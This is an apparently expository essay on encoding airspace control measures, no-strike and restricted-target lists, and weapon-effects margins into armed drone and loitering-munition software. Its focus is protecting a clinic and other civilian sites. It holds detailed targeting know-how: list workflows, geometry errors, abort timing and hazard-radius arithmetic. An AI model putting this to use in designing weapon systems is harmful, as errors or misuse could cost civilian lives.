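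The data for a shape can include a copy of another outline or a reference to it. EUROCONTROL's example is R-4912, a restricted area in Nevada that consists of a rectangle minus three other areas. Two of the three are references to neighbouring restricted areas, so if the authority redraws one of those neighbours, R-4804A, R-4912 changes too. A reference keeps the two shapes consistent, but the computer that uses it has to fetch the other outline and calculate the result. A copy avoids that work but goes out of date when the original changes.

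Copies are the better choice for a drone that may lose its datalink. The ground station can resolve all references before take-off, load the finished shapes and record which version of each source it used. EUROCONTROL also advises against reference chains of more than two or three levels because they become hard to interpret.

### Geometry faults and how they show

Well-structured airspace data can still contain errors. EUROCONTROL's sample, in an earlier version of the page, contains two, one of which is an airspace whose lifetime begins in the year "20010". The file is written in XML, whose standard date type allows years of more than four digits, so an automatic format check would probably accept the date. Software that used it would then treat the airspace as nonexistent for almost 18,000 years.

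The other error is an *unclosed polygon*, an outline that does not return to its starting point. In the printed fragment, one half of a fictitious control area starts at 51.99° north and ends at 53.92° north, about 214 km away. The other half closes correctly. Some programs join the ends with a straight line, which adds a 214 km boundary that is not in the data, while others reject the shape or leave the gap.

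A gap in an area's boundary can reverse the result when software checks whether a point is inside. A common method draws a ray from the point, for instance due east, and counts the edges it crosses. An odd number means the point is inside. If a square no-fire area is missing its eastern edge, a ray from the middle crosses no edges, so the software places the point outside and permits fire into the area. A ray from a point directly west of the square crosses only the western edge, so the software blocks fire where no restriction applies. Checking that the boundary's first and last points match catches the fault before the data is loaded.

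*Swapped coordinates* are often easy to see. AIXM's sample gives latitude first, while some web mapping formats put longitude first. A program that swaps the coordinates of a point in the Irish Sea, at 53.9° north and 5.9° west, places it in the Indian Ocean. A range check misses the error because both numbers are possible latitudes, but anyone looking at the map would notice it. The error is harder to spot where latitude and longitude are similar. At 36° north and 37° east, in northern Syria, a swap moves the point only about 140 km, into southern Turkey. Rejecting any measure that lies outside the area of operations is a useful check.

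A *wrong map datum* produces a smaller and less visible error. A datum is the model of the Earth's shape and position from which coordinates are measured, and the same coordinates can refer to places tens or hundreds of metres apart under different datums. Suppose the clinic's outline comes from an old paper map and is stored 150 m too far east as a result. If the compound is 100 m wide from east to west, the stored outline begins 50 m beyond it and protects none of it. Every other shape from the same map shifts by about the same distance and direction, so the shapes still fit together and the display looks right. The error shows only when someone compares a stored point with a surveyed one or lays the outlines over an accurately positioned satellite image.

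Heights can also be confused because they are measured from different references. *JP3-52 Joint Airspace Control Codes* defines some airspace by height above sea level, some by height above an airport and some by flight level, which is measured from a standard air pressure rather than a physical surface. When the air pressure at sea level is 20 hectopascals below the standard, a flight level is roughly 165 m lower than its nominal height. A satellite receiver calculates height above the surface of a mathematical model of the Earth, which can differ from sea level by up to about 100 m.

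In corridor H7, the most likely confusion is between height above ground and height above sea level. The corridor runs from 150 to 450 m above ground, which is 750 to 1,050 m above sea level. If software reads "150 to 450 m" as heights above sea level, it places the whole corridor underground, and a drone flying 300 m above the ground would pass through the helicopters' airspace without triggering the limit. Comparing the lower limit with a terrain map would reveal this error. On a coastal plain 10 m above sea level, the same error could easily be missed, so a test flight there would not show that the software handles heights correctly.

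The last fault concerns *a line that does not identify its restricted side*. *JP3-52 Joint Airspace Control Codes* uses words such as "beyond" for the coordinated fire line and the fire support coordination line. Staff know which side that is because they know where their own troops are. A list of points contains no such information, so programmers often rely on the order of the points. For a line from A to B and a target P, they calculate

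s = (Bx − Ax)(Py − Ay) − (By − Ay)(Px − Ax)

where x is the distance east and y the distance north. A positive s means that P lies to the left of someone travelling from A to B. With A at (0, 3,000), B at (10,000, 3,000) and P at (4,000, 5,000), s is 20 million, so the target lies on the left, to the north. If another system stores the same line from B to A, s becomes minus 20 million, and the software applies the northern rule to the south.

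The line looks the same on the map in both cases, but shading the restricted side reveals the error, as does checking that a known friendly position falls on the near side. The formula also treats the line as endless, so it assigns a side to a target 3 km past the last point, whether or not the commander meant the line to extend that far. Staff can avoid both problems by storing the restricted side as a closed area with an outer edge that the issuing headquarters has approved.

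## Putting no-strike and restricted-target lists on board

The no-strike list and the restricted target list begin as records in an intelligence database, whereas most control measures begin as lines and areas that a commander draws. Someone has to give each record a shape and a rule before a drone can enforce it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) describes how the United States produces these records. The Pentagon at first limited the instruction to official readers and later released it.

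The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) replaced two documents from 2007, one on no-strike policy and one on estimating collateral damage. Defense Daily names one edition from after 2015, 3160.01C, and describes it as classified. Another edition appears to date from 2021, but its contents are not publicly known. The procedures below therefore come from the 2015 edition, and a developer would have to check them against the current text.

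### From nomination to distribution

Almost anyone who works with the force can nominate a site for protection. The Joint Chiefs of Staff expect nominations from the services, intelligence agencies, coalition partners and civilian departments, and warn that interested parties may also submit them by phone, by fax or in person. People without access to the database pass the details to a coordinator. For the clinic in the running example, a good nomination would include the clinic's name, outline and coordinates, the accuracy of those coordinates and, if known, the number of staff and their working hours.

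The nomination goes to the intelligence organisation responsible for that type of site, which checks the category code (43420 for a medical clinic). The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) supervises this work and looks for duplicate records, names that do not match their identification numbers, and inaccurate city-centre coordinates. An analyst at the combatant command, the US headquarters for a region such as the Middle East, also verifies the nomination. Lawyers, civil affairs staff and coalition liaison officers should then review the list, and the combatant commander is responsible for approving it.

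Staff produce the first draft of a list by searching the database for a core set of codes. The set includes medical sites, schools, places of worship, refugee camps and dams, but not housing, so an apartment block may be protected under the law of war without being on the list. If an analyst has coded a clinic as a warehouse, the search will miss it, and the drone's software cannot detect the error.

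A command may also add a site to a list before anyone has verified it, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff call prudent when the site is at risk. The drone should enforce an unverified entry like any other.

The list must be kept in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), DIA's store of intelligence on foreign forces and infrastructure, which is also the main way of distributing it. Units without a connection receive the list by e-mail, message or web page. Staff must check every target against the latest list before an attack. The instruction calls for updates at a pace that suits the operation but sets no fixed interval, so it gives designers no maximum age for the drone's copy.

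### Different rules for the two lists

An entry on the no-strike list protects a site until an authorised person finds that its status has changed. An entry on the restricted target list identifies a lawful target and limits how forces may attack it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give political, environmental and intelligence concerns as possible reasons for these limits. Each entry on the restricted target list includes the limits on effects, the command that asked for them, the reason and the authority that can approve an attack.

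If an army wants to use an enemy-held bridge next week, the restricted-target list might allow strikes on vehicles crossing the bridge but forbid any weapon that could damage the span. Another entry might require the joint force commander's approval for any strike on a military telephone exchange that intelligence staff are listening to.

Let N mean that the target is on the no-strike list and T that it is on the restricted target list. Let M mean that the entry permits the weapon, E that the expected effects stay within the entry's limits, and P that the drone holds any approval the entry requires. The check against the lists is then:

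lists allow release = not N and (not T or (M and E and P))

The result is true for the bridge if the weapon is small enough. It is false for the clinic with any weapon or approval, because N is true. A true result means only that the lists do not block the strike, and the other release checks still apply.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff require the restricted target list to be "separate and distinct" from the no-strike list, mainly because their entries have different legal status. Merging the lists in software would also cause practical problems. If every entry could be lifted with approval, an operator who had cleared several restricted targets that week would see the same prompt for the clinic and might clear it out of habit. If no entry could be lifted, the software would block lawful strikes on the telephone exchange, giving crews a reason to ask for the whole check to be turned off.

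Separate lists also help staff find mistakes. Whenever one list changes, the command has to compare it with the others, and any site listed as both protected and targetable reveals an error. If the drone finds such a site, it should block the strike and report the conflict.

### Why a record needs an outline

Under the 2015 instruction, facilities in the database need a centre point and corner points. But a no-strike list only has to include one coordinate per entry, so software that imports the list without the underlying records may receive a single point for each facility, without the corners.

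The clinic compound measures 100 by 60 m. A circle with a 30 m radius around its centre covers less than half of it. Increasing the radius to 59 m covers the whole compound, but also about 4,900 square metres of neighbouring land. If the stored point marks a gate in the middle of the western side instead of the centre, the 59 m circle leaves at least the eastern 41 m unprotected. The coordinate alone does not show which point the analyst chose.

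The Joint Chiefs of Staff require coordinates for protected sites to be as accurate as those for targets. They warn that coordinates from some coarser image sources, including a standard image set with 5 m resolution, are not accurate enough for automated tools that estimate collateral damage. The list records how the analyst obtained each coordinate, so a ground station can flag the poor ones before take-off and request better data.

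A protected building on a military base, such as a hospital, needs its own outline and category code. Staff must assume that the building serves a protected function unless they have confirmed otherwise. The base goes on the target list and the building on the no-strike list. They sometimes share an identification number, with a suffix and a category code to distinguish them. If a programmer uses the number alone as the key, the record for the base can overwrite the record for the hospital.

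The outlines also have to be updated when sites change. In February 2026, a US missile hit a school in Minab, Iran. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that a fence had separated the school from the neighbouring base by 2016.

### What the 90-day imagery rule covers

Before a strike, commands should ensure that the images used in the collateral damage estimate are no more than 90 days old. The joint force commander or a formally designated representative may extend this to 180 days if intelligence shows no sign that nearby protected objects have changed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff add in a footnote that the rule does not imply a standard for refreshing the intelligence database.

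The rule therefore applies to the images for a particular strike. It doesn't guarantee that anyone has reviewed the no-strike records in the past 90 days, or even in the past ten years. The word "should" also makes the rule weaker than an absolute requirement.

A recent image can also miss a change. Suppose a satellite photographed the engagement area on 1 March and the drone flies on 12 May, when the image is 72 days old. If a second clinic opened in a former house on 10 March, the image passes the test but predates the clinic. Even a photograph from 11 May might show only an ordinary house. The extension to 180 days has a similar weakness, since intelligence may show no sign of change only because nobody has looked.

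A single "last updated" date can hide the difference between the age of a site's image and the age of the last review of its function, so the record needs a separate date for each. When either date is old, the ground station should request a new review and keep the protection in force.

The same applies to the "expected duration of occupancy" that commands should encourage nominators to provide. A field hospital may plan to stay for 60 days but remain for 90. Software that treats day 60 as an expiry date would remove its protection while patients were still inside.

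### The old database and its delayed replacement

GAO's *Defense Intelligence* (2020), an audit by the US Congress's audit agency, found that MIDB could no longer meet demand. People had to update much of it by hand, it could not hold all the information that forces needed, and hundreds of other tools and systems depended on it. DIA had begun work in 2018 on a replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS). DIA planned to run the two systems in parallel for several years, with only limited improvements to MIDB.

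The audit examined the risks of developing MARS and how DIA consulted its users, but did not test the accuracy of the no-strike records. DIA issued a detailed plan for consulting users in June 2021, and GAO has since closed its only recommendation as implemented, but neither is evidence that the records improved.

The date for full operation has slipped. In November 2023, ExecutiveGov (2023) reported that DIA's director expected it in 2025. A year later, Defense One's *DIA's AI-powered intel repository will be fully operational about a year late* (2024) gave 2026. Defense Daily's *DIA’s New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability* gave early 2026, with MIDB to be retired afterward.

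By June 2026, both systems were still in use and the full move to MARS was years behind schedule, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Non-public targeting doctrine, revised in April, still described MIDB as the national database for all target and no-strike lists. While both systems are in use, a drone's ground station should record which one supplied each entry. If their entries conflict on whether a site is protected, the station should load the site as protected and refer the conflict to a person.

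A drone's copy of the no-strike or restricted-target list can match the official targeting database exactly and still be wrong about the buildings below, because some information never reaches either list and entries can be out of date. The Los Angeles Times also reported that at least two tools that analysts use to record remarks on imagery have historically not been connected to that database. In the mid-2010s, data on some low-priority places, such as Syria, turned out to be 10 or 20 years old. Before the 2026 campaign in Iran, analysts reportedly updated mobile and higher-threat sites first and left fixed locations for later (Aydogan 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, relaying CNN).

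### Full list or mission extract

The revised doctrine that the Los Angeles Times described urges the targeting community to "not rely on local databases". A list on board a drone is a local database, but the drone needs one because it may lose its datalink. Designers must choose whether to load the full regional list or an extract for the mission.

Suppose the region measures 400 by 300 km and has 12,000 no-strike entries, spread evenly. An extract covering the engagement area and a 5 km margin on every side measures 20 by 16 km and contains about 32 entries. Before a flight, a person can check each of these outlines against a recent image, which nobody could do for all 12,000.

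The extract must include the boundary of the area it covers. A missing entry shows that the list has no protected site at a location only if that location is inside the boundary, so the software should block all use of force outside it. If a commander extends the engagement area 8 km east during the flight, the drone should reject the extension until it has received the entries for the new ground. A drone carrying the full list could accept the extension at once.

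The selection can also lose entries, because many programs select records by their centre points. If a hospital complex is 400 m wide and its centre is 150 m outside the extract's boundary, it reaches 50 m inside, but such a program would omit it. The program has to test the whole outline.

### Labels and the risk of capture

A captured drone carrying the full list would reveal much more than one carrying an extract. The enemy already knows where most hospitals are, and some aid organisations give their locations to all sides through humanitarian notification. But omissions from the list would also show which sites the force does not know about. An enemy could place weapons in a listed building, expecting the drone not to strike it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask US civilian agencies and coalition partners to report where they operate, so some entries may reveal the locations of staff who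 have tried to avoid attention.

Restricted-target entries are more sensitive because an enemy who reads one learns that the force has found a military site. The reason for the restriction can be even more damaging to reveal. If the entry for the telephone exchange gives "loss of intelligence" as the reason, the enemy will stop using the exchange.

The designers can reduce the damage by loading plain exclusion zones, which contain a shape and no explanation. This works for a no-strike site, because the shape is enough to block a strike, but not for a restricted target such as the bridge, where the software also needs a list of the permitted weapons. A plain zone without an identifier is also harder to update, because headquarters cannot specify which zone to change.

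One compromise is to give every entry a random number and keep the table that matches numbers to real sites only at the ground station. An operator with a working link can still see that zone 17 is a clinic. The number has to be random because an enemy could reverse a scrambled version of the database number by trying every possible database number.

| Information | On the drone | At the ground station |
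|---|---|---|
| Outline and random number | Yes | Yes |
| Version and area covered | Yes | Yes |
| Site name and category | No | Yes |
| Staff numbers and working hours | No | Only if needed for the collateral damage estimate |
| Permitted weapons and effects, for restricted targets | Yes | Yes |
| Required approval, for restricted targets | As a code | Yes |
| Reason for the restriction | No | Only for authorised staff |

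Access controls on the database protect the records only until they are loaded onto the drone. Defense One reported that MARS would manage access down to individual people and devices, which could stop a ground station from downloading records it does not need.

Encryption helps protect the lists if the drone crashes and loses power, provided that the key was only in temporary memory. While the drone is flying, its software needs to read the outlines, so a skilled enemy who captures it with the power on may be able to read them too. Some designers might have the drone erase its lists when capture seems likely. The software should disable the weapons before it erases the lists, because otherwise the drone would briefly be armed with no record of the clinic. It should keep the weapons disabled even if the alarm turns out to be false.

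### Who may remove an entry

A no-strike site can lose its protection if the enemy uses it for military purposes, such as storing weapons in a school. Under the 2015 instruction, staff then create a second record with a "hostile" category code and keep the original no-strike code. Before a strike, the command must also move the site from the no-strike list to a target list and record the time and reason. Normally, only the combatant commander or a designated representative may change the site's status. If the site shows no sign of returning to its old function after 12 months, the command should work with the analysts to remove the no-strike record.

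Software that treated the hostile code as permission to fire would skip the commander's decision. For a site with both military and civilian uses, the database may contain only a written remark, which a program could easily misread. The drone should therefore keep its block until it receives a signed removal that names the entry.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff allow forces to act before the lists change if intelligence confirms military use and the strike is urgent, or if troops are taking fire from the site. These exceptions also depend on people's judgment. If a force makes the clinic's block impossible to lift in flight, it cannot use these exceptions with that drone.

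The drone should not remove an entry just because its cameras detect military activity, since a site's legal status depends on how people are using it. Army lorries outside the clinic may be delivering wounded soldiers, and the no-strike categories include military medical facilities. An enemy could also park a rocket launcher by the gate to provoke a strike. The Joint Chiefs of Staff cite the Geneva rule that a hospital may lose protection only after a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, has gone unheeded, and camera images cannot show whether anyone has given that warning.

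Errors would also be common even with a good detector. Suppose the enemy misuses 1 in 500 protected sites, and the detector recognises 95% of the misused sites but wrongly flags 2% of the others. Among 10,000 sites, it would flag 19 of the 20 misused ones and about 200 others. If every flagged site were removed from the list, roughly 11 out of 12 removals would expose a site that was still entitled to protection.

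Adding entries is different, and the rule for unverified sites offers a precedent. If the camera detects a red cross on an unlisted roof, the drone can block fire there and ask a person to check. Let L be the entries loaded before take-off, A those added in flight, and D the removals signed by an authorised person. The protected set is then:

protected = (L ∪ A) − D

The software may add to A but never to D. An enemy can exploit this by painting a red cross on an ammunition store, and the drone will hold its fire there until someone reviews the image.

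## Limiting where weapon effects fall as well as where the vehicle goes

A no-fire area prohibits both fires and "their effects", but a geofence restricts only the drone's position, so it enforces neither prohibition. Suppose the drone in the example circles 3 km from the clinic and attacks a lorry parked 120 m from the compound's wall. The drone has stayed within all its flight boundaries, and its aimpoint is outside the clinic's outline. But if the weapon can cause harm up to 150 m away, its effects can reach 30 m into the compound.

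### Four limits

The software needs a separate limit for each of the following.

| Limit | What the software checks | Where it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle position | Where the drone is and where it is heading | Restricted operations zone, transit corridor |
| Aimpoint | The point the operator wants to hit | Engagement area, kill box |
| Weapon path | The space the weapon crosses on its way | Transit corridor in use |
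| Effects footprint | The ground where the weapon may cause harm, with an allowance for error | No-fire area, clinic |

The aimpoint limit matters for areas that permit force. A kill box waives coordination only for targets inside it, so a target 20 m outside doesn't qualify just because the weapon's effects would reach into the box. For the clinic, the aimpoint limit may be redundant, because an aimpoint inside the clinic always puts part of the footprint there too.

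The weapon path is the easiest of the four to forget. Suppose the drone is 500 m west of corridor H7 and 800 m above the ground, and fires a small missile in a straight line at a target 500 m east of the corridor. The drone, the aimpoint and the footprint are all outside H7. But the missile enters through the top of the corridor, 450 m above the ground, travels more than 600 m through the helicopters' airspace, and leaves through the eastern side at a height of 200 m. While H7 is active, its rule for fires should block this shot unless the controlling agency has authorised it.

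A guided weapon corrects its course as it flies, so its path is hard to predict exactly. The software should test a tube of space around the expected path, wide enough to contain the corrections. It also has to check the corridor for the time when the weapon will pass through it, which may be some seconds after release.

### Expanding the protected outline

The software could keep the footprint off the clinic by drawing a circle around every proposed aimpoint and checking for overlap. Expanding the clinic's outline by the circle's radius before take-off is simpler, because the software then only has to check in flight whether the aimpoint lies inside the larger shape. Both methods give the same answer for a single aimpoint, but weapons with different effects need different expanded outlines.

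The distance combines an effects radius with allowances for error. All the figures here are invented. The weapon can cause harm up to 150 m from where it bursts. It steers by camera towards the target, which may be 20 m from the coordinates the software checked. The weapon may miss by another 30 m, and the clinic's stored outline may be 10 m out of place.

Adding everything gives

150 + 20 + 30 + 10 = 210 m

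The alternative is to combine the three errors by root sum of squares, which means squaring each one, adding the squares and taking the square root:

150 + √(20² + 30² + 10²) = 150 + 37.4, or about 187 m

The effects radius stays outside the square root because it is not an error. Putting it inside gives 155 m, which leaves only 5 m for all three errors together.

A correctly expanded rectangle has rounded corners, which software usually draws as a series of short straight lines. If each corner has only two lines, with their ends on the curve, the boundary runs up to 16 m inside the intended one. Using eight lines reduces the gap to about 1 m, and drawing the lines outside the curve removes it.

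### When to add errors and when to combine them

Root sum of squares relies on the fact that independent errors seldom all reach their full size in the same direction. It is defensible if tests have shown that the errors are independent and scatter around zero, and that all the figures have the same confidence level.

Real errors often fail one of those conditions. Smoke over the target can spoil both the drone's estimate of the target's position and the weapon's aim, so the 20 m and the 30 m may both be too small at the same time. A constant shift, such as the wrong map datum that moved the clinic's outline, does not scatter, so the staff must correct it or add it in full. Simple addition is also right when the figures are firm engineering limits, or when nobody has tested whether the errors are independent.

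Even 210 m does not guarantee the clinic's safety. If the three figures are 90 percent values (nine errors in ten are smaller) and the errors follow a bell-shaped distribution, one combined error in ten exceeds 37 m. About one in 370 exceeds the 60 m allowed by adding the three figures. Only some of those errors would carry the weapon towards the clinic, but the bell-shaped distribution is least reliable for rare, large errors.

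The Joint Chiefs of Staff use root sum of squares in their 2015 instruction to combine delivery error with target location error, both at 90 percent. That is reasonable for an estimate that a trained analyst prepares and a commander reviews before a strike. An onboard limit runs without that review, and patients bear the risk. Adding the two errors is the better default for the clinic, at least until someone has evidence that they are independent.

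### Collateral hazard areas

American planners use much the same geometry. A *collateral effects radius* is the distance within which a given weapon, used in a given way, poses an unacceptable risk to civilians and civilian objects. Analysts measure it from the aimpoint or the edge of the target to draw a *collateral hazard area*, then look for civilian objects inside. For a moving target, the Joint Chiefs of Staff also let analysts measure the radius outwards from the civilian objects along the target's likely route. This is the expanded outline again, and it suits a drone because the protected places stay still while the target moves.

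The collateral effects radius already includes the delivery and target location errors. If a developer enters it as a radius without errors and adds them again, the software closes more ground than necessary. The opposite mistake is worse, because entering a 150 m radius without errors as a complete one leaves them out. Neither mistake produces an error message, so the data record should state which errors the radius includes. The collateral effects radius does not include the error in the clinic's outline, so the software has to add that separately.

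The radius marks where the probability of harm falls below a threshold that the force has accepted, so people outside it can still be harmed. For the first three levels of the American analysis, that threshold is a 10 percent chance that a person standing unprotected in the open suffers a serious wound. The next level uses damage to buildings instead and assumes that civilians are indoors, so its radius would be too small for a clinic whose patients queue in the yard or lie in tents.

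The American method can still allow a strike when a civilian object lies inside the collateral hazard area, but analysts must first look more closely and perhaps propose another weapon or method. If the object is still at risk, they estimate the casualties, and a commander decides whether the expected harm is excessive. A hard block at the edge of the expanded outline is therefore stricter. This is easy to justify for the clinic, but for an ordinary house, a force might prefer a block that a person can lift once the analysis is complete.

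### What the margin costs

When the software pushes an outline with area A and perimeter P outwards by a distance r, the new area is

A + P × r + π × r²

The second term covers the strips along the sides, and the third covers the rounded corners, which together make one full circle. For the clinic compound, A is 6,000 square metres and P is 320 m. With r at 210 m, the exclusion area is 6,000 + 67,200 + 138,500, or about 212,000 square metres, which is 35 times the area of the compound. Most of it comes from the corners.

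One such exclusion takes up about a third of a percent of the engagement area. A hundred of them, all inside the area and not overlapping, would close about 21 of its 60 square kilometres, or 35%. If the sites were placed at random, some exclusions would overlap and the closed share would be nearer 30%. If the order bars weapon effects as well as aimpoints outside the engagement area, aimpoints must also stay at least 210 m inside its boundary, which removes 11% of the area even without any no-strike sites.

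Planners who see a third of their area closed will be tempted to reduce the margins. At this size, each metre they take off the expansion reopens about 1,640 square metres per site. Switching from addition to root sum of squares reduces the exclusion to about 176,000 square metres per site and reopens some 3.5 square kilometres across the hundred sites. The clinics and their listed locations stay the same, so someone reading the map may think it is as cautious as before. The temptation is greater in a dense town, where the full margins may leave no permitted aimpoint.

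There are sound ways to shrink the exclusion. Halving the effects radius while the errors stay the same reduces the expansion to 135 m, and the hundred sites then close about 18% of the area. Moving the aimpoint to the far side of a large target can also help. So can a better survey of the clinic, especially if planners add their errors. Reducing the outline error from 10 m to 2 m then takes 8 m off the margin, compared with little more than 1 m under root sum of squares.

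The danger is that someone changes the number without changing the risk. Peacetime practice offers a partial remedy. The U.S. Army requires written authorisation for deviations from its safety rules on training ranges, including those that let unauthorised people into a weapon's danger zone, and the document must cite the chapter and paragraph concerned. The wartime method accepts more risk than those rules, so its figures will differ, but a force can require the same kind of written authorisation. If the software stores the clinic's surveyed outline, the effects radius and each error separately, a reviewer can see which figure changed, who changed it and on what evidence, all of which a single pre-expanded shape would hide.

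### When the vehicle is the weapon

A loitering munition is an uncrewed aircraft that circles over an area, looks for a target, then dives into it and explodes. The aircraft is the weapon, so its effects footprint travels with it for the whole flight, and its final dive takes it to the aimpoint. An armed drone with its weapons secured may reasonably fly over the clinic, but a loitering munition that fails there brings its warhead down with it.

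Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, studied 24 loitering munitions using public sources. Manufacturers say that, for most of these weapons, an operator approves each attack and can "wave off" the munition if, for example, a civilian walks into view. One Israeli maker advertises that the operator of its Harop can abort an attack and try again with the same munition. These are sales claims, and Bode and Watts stress how little outsiders can verify. An automatic abort may also serve a purpose other than protecting civilians. The older Harpy homes in on radar signals and can break off and resume circling if the radar shuts down, but the loss of a signal does not show who is near the antenna.

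Any abort stops working at some point before impact, which designers can find by adding up the delays. Suppose the video reaches the operator 0.5 seconds late, the operator takes 1.5 seconds to react, the command takes 0.5 seconds to arrive, and the munition needs 1.5 seconds to pull out of its dive. At 50 m/s, the munition covers 200 m in those 4 seconds, so an operator who sees a child step into the street when the munition is 150 m away can no longer prevent the strike. Onboard software that detects the problem in 0.2 seconds needs only 1.7 seconds, or 85 m, though it has to recognise the child first. The operator's screen should show when it is too late to abort, because the operator may otherwise rely on an abort button that no longer works.

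A munition that aborts its dive still carries its explosives, and after pulling up it continues over the target in roughly the same direction. If a clinic lies 400 m beyond the target, the munition will pass low over the patients, perhaps with little battery left. Before the dive begins, the software should check the ground beyond the target as well as the target itself, and confirm that the munition could still reach a place to come down safely after an abort. If no approach direction meets both conditions, the software should block the attack.

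Failures need the same treatment. If the motor stops at a height of 300 m and the wings are intact, a munition that glides 8 m forward for each metre it descends can come down anywhere within 2.4 km, an area of about 18 square kilometres. Designers can instead make a failed munition drop rather than glide. Ignoring air resistance, one that was flying at 40 m/s lands about 310 m ahead. If the warhead could burst on landing, adding the 150 m effects radius means the flight path has to stay at least 460 m from the clinic, before any allowance for error.

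Keeping the warhead unarmed until the final dive reduces that risk considerably, but an unarmed munition can still hit someone, catch fire or lie unexploded where children find it. Many loitering munitions also rely on satellite signals, which an enemy can jam or falsify, and a munition with a false position will apply all its limits in the wrong place.

### What a fixed radius misses

The effects radius describes the weapon, but much of the harm depends on the weapon's surroundings. Article 36 (2025), a British organisation that campaigns on weapons and civilian harm, separates primary effects, which come from the munition itself, from secondary effects such as flying debris, shattered glass and collapsing buildings. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that they have not characterised blast debris, although forces have observed that it is a significant danger to civilians. They also warn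 that the radius can be significantly larger on flat, open ground than in their tables.

The American method does not account for secondary explosions, because nobody can predict them consistently. If the lorry 300 m from the clinic carries ammunition, the exploding cargo may reach the compound even though the footprint of the drone's weapon stops well short of it. The method also assumes that the weapon works as designed. Larger margins are a poor answer to either problem, since no particular margin would be large enough. A commander can forbid attacks on suspected ammunition lorries near protected sites, and software can enforce that rule once a person has identified such a lorry.

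Bagshaw, in *Reducing the humanitarian impact of the use of explosive weapons*, a 2017 United Nations compilation of military policy, describes how the loss of water and electricity harms many more people than those near the explosion. A transformer 900 m from the clinic is far outside the 210 m margin, yet destroying it could stop the clinic's refrigerators and operating lights. Software can account for this only if someone has recorded the connection and given the transformer its own outline. Bagshaw also argues that an understanding of a weapon's effects should include how forces actually use the weapon and how streets and buildings change what it does, as well as technical data.

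People also move while a weapon falls. In a 25-second fall, someone walking at 1.4 m/s covers 35 m, and a bus at 36 km/h covers 250 m, more than the whole margin around the clinic. The American method leaves out passers-by and traffic that nobody could have predicted. Bagshaw instead recommends that forces presume civilians are present wherever there are signs of habitation, and that they not fire if they cannot assess the risk.

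The gap widens with a loitering munition that may strike an hour after launch. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) holds that users of autonomous weapons must account for all reasonably foreseeable and relevant changes between activation and strike, and that they can do so only under strict constraints on the weapon and its surroundings. Software can enforce two such constraints, a short active period and a small area.

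Finally, every margin rests on the assumption that the operator has identified the target correctly. According to operational feedback cited by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. If an operator mistakes an ambulance for a military lorry 300 m from the clinic, the drone's position, aimpoint, weapon path and footprint can all pass their checks.

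## Enforcing a boundary while the vehicle moves

The release checks run when the drone is about to fire, but the check on its own position must run throughout the flight. *Defining a Good Geofence for UAS*, a set of NASA slides by Hayhurst, Dill and colleagues, breaks geofencing into four steps: load the limits, navigate within them, identify impending violations and act to avoid them. The slides' example of a failure is a drone that flew away from Fort Huachuca, an army post in Arizona. In the running example, the drone's main movement limit is corridor H7, which it may not enter without authorisation while the corridor is active.

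### From position to action

The software starts with an estimate of the drone's position, speed and direction, and of how large the position error could be. It then checks whether the position is inside the stored outline, either by counting ray crossings as before or by calculating the *winding number*. Someone standing inside a zone and watching a person walk once around its boundary would turn through a full circle, while someone outside would turn one way and then back. The software adds up the same angles, and a total of 360° means the drone is inside.

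NASA's Safeguard geofencing system for small and midsize drones uses both methods (Young, Dill and colleagues, *SAFEGUARD*). A programming error is unlikely to affect both in the same way. But both read the same stored outline, so neither can detect that the outline is in the wrong place.

*A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Vagal, Markantonakis and Shepherd, 2021) reports that each check took about 0.27 seconds on a drone that cost less than $500, compared with 0.006 seconds in a simulator. At 40 m/s, the drone in the example covers about 11 m in 0.27 seconds. It could cut across the corner of a zone between two checks, so the software should check the line between successive positions as well as the positions.

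The software then predicts where the drone will be at each moment over the next few seconds. Helicopter corridor H7 becomes active at 18:00, and the drone needs 25 seconds to cross it. If the drone enters at 17:59:45, it will still be inside for the first ten seconds of helicopter traffic, so the software should refuse the crossing.

The last step is to act while the drone can still turn away, which depends on how much room it needs.

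### How much room a turn needs

A fixed-wing aircraft turns by banking, and in a level turn its radius is

R = V² / (g × tan φ)

where V is its speed through the air, g is 9.81 m/s² and φ is the bank angle. At 40 m/s and 30° of bank, R is 283 m. In the worst case, the drone is flying straight at the boundary. It stops getting closer once it has turned through 90°, by which time the turn has carried it forward by one radius.

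It also moves forward before the turn begins. Suppose the sensors, software and controls need 1 second to respond and the drone needs 2 seconds to roll into the bank. Treating the roll as straight flight is slightly cautious, because the drone starts to turn before the roll is complete. With a position error e of 30 m, a delay t₁ and a roll time t₂, the margin in still air is

M = V(t₁ + t₂) + R + e = 120 + 283 + 30 = 433 m

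or about 430 m.

A wind of 10 m/s towards the boundary increases the margin in three ways. The drone now covers 150 m in the first 3 seconds instead of 120 m. The wind also carries it along throughout the turn. And after 90° the wind is still pushing it towards the boundary, so it has to keep turning until its own motion away from the boundary cancels the wind. It reaches that point at an angle χ for which cos χ = −w/V, where w is the wind speed. Here χ is 104.5°, or 1.82 radians, and the turn takes 12.9 seconds. The full formula, with χ in radians, is

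M = (V + w)(t₁ + t₂) + R × sin χ + w × χ × R/V + e

= 150 + 274 + 129 + 30 = 583 m

or about 580 m. A programmer who adds the wind only to the straight part gets 463 m, and the drone could then end up 120 m inside the corridor. At 20 m/s of wind, the margin grows to about 750 m.

These margins are for a head-on approach. In still air, a drone approaching at 30° to the boundary needs only about 130 m, and one flying parallel to it needs little more than the position error. A fixed 580 m strip around every zone would close a lot of usable airspace, so it is better for the software to recalculate the margin from the current speed, direction and wind.

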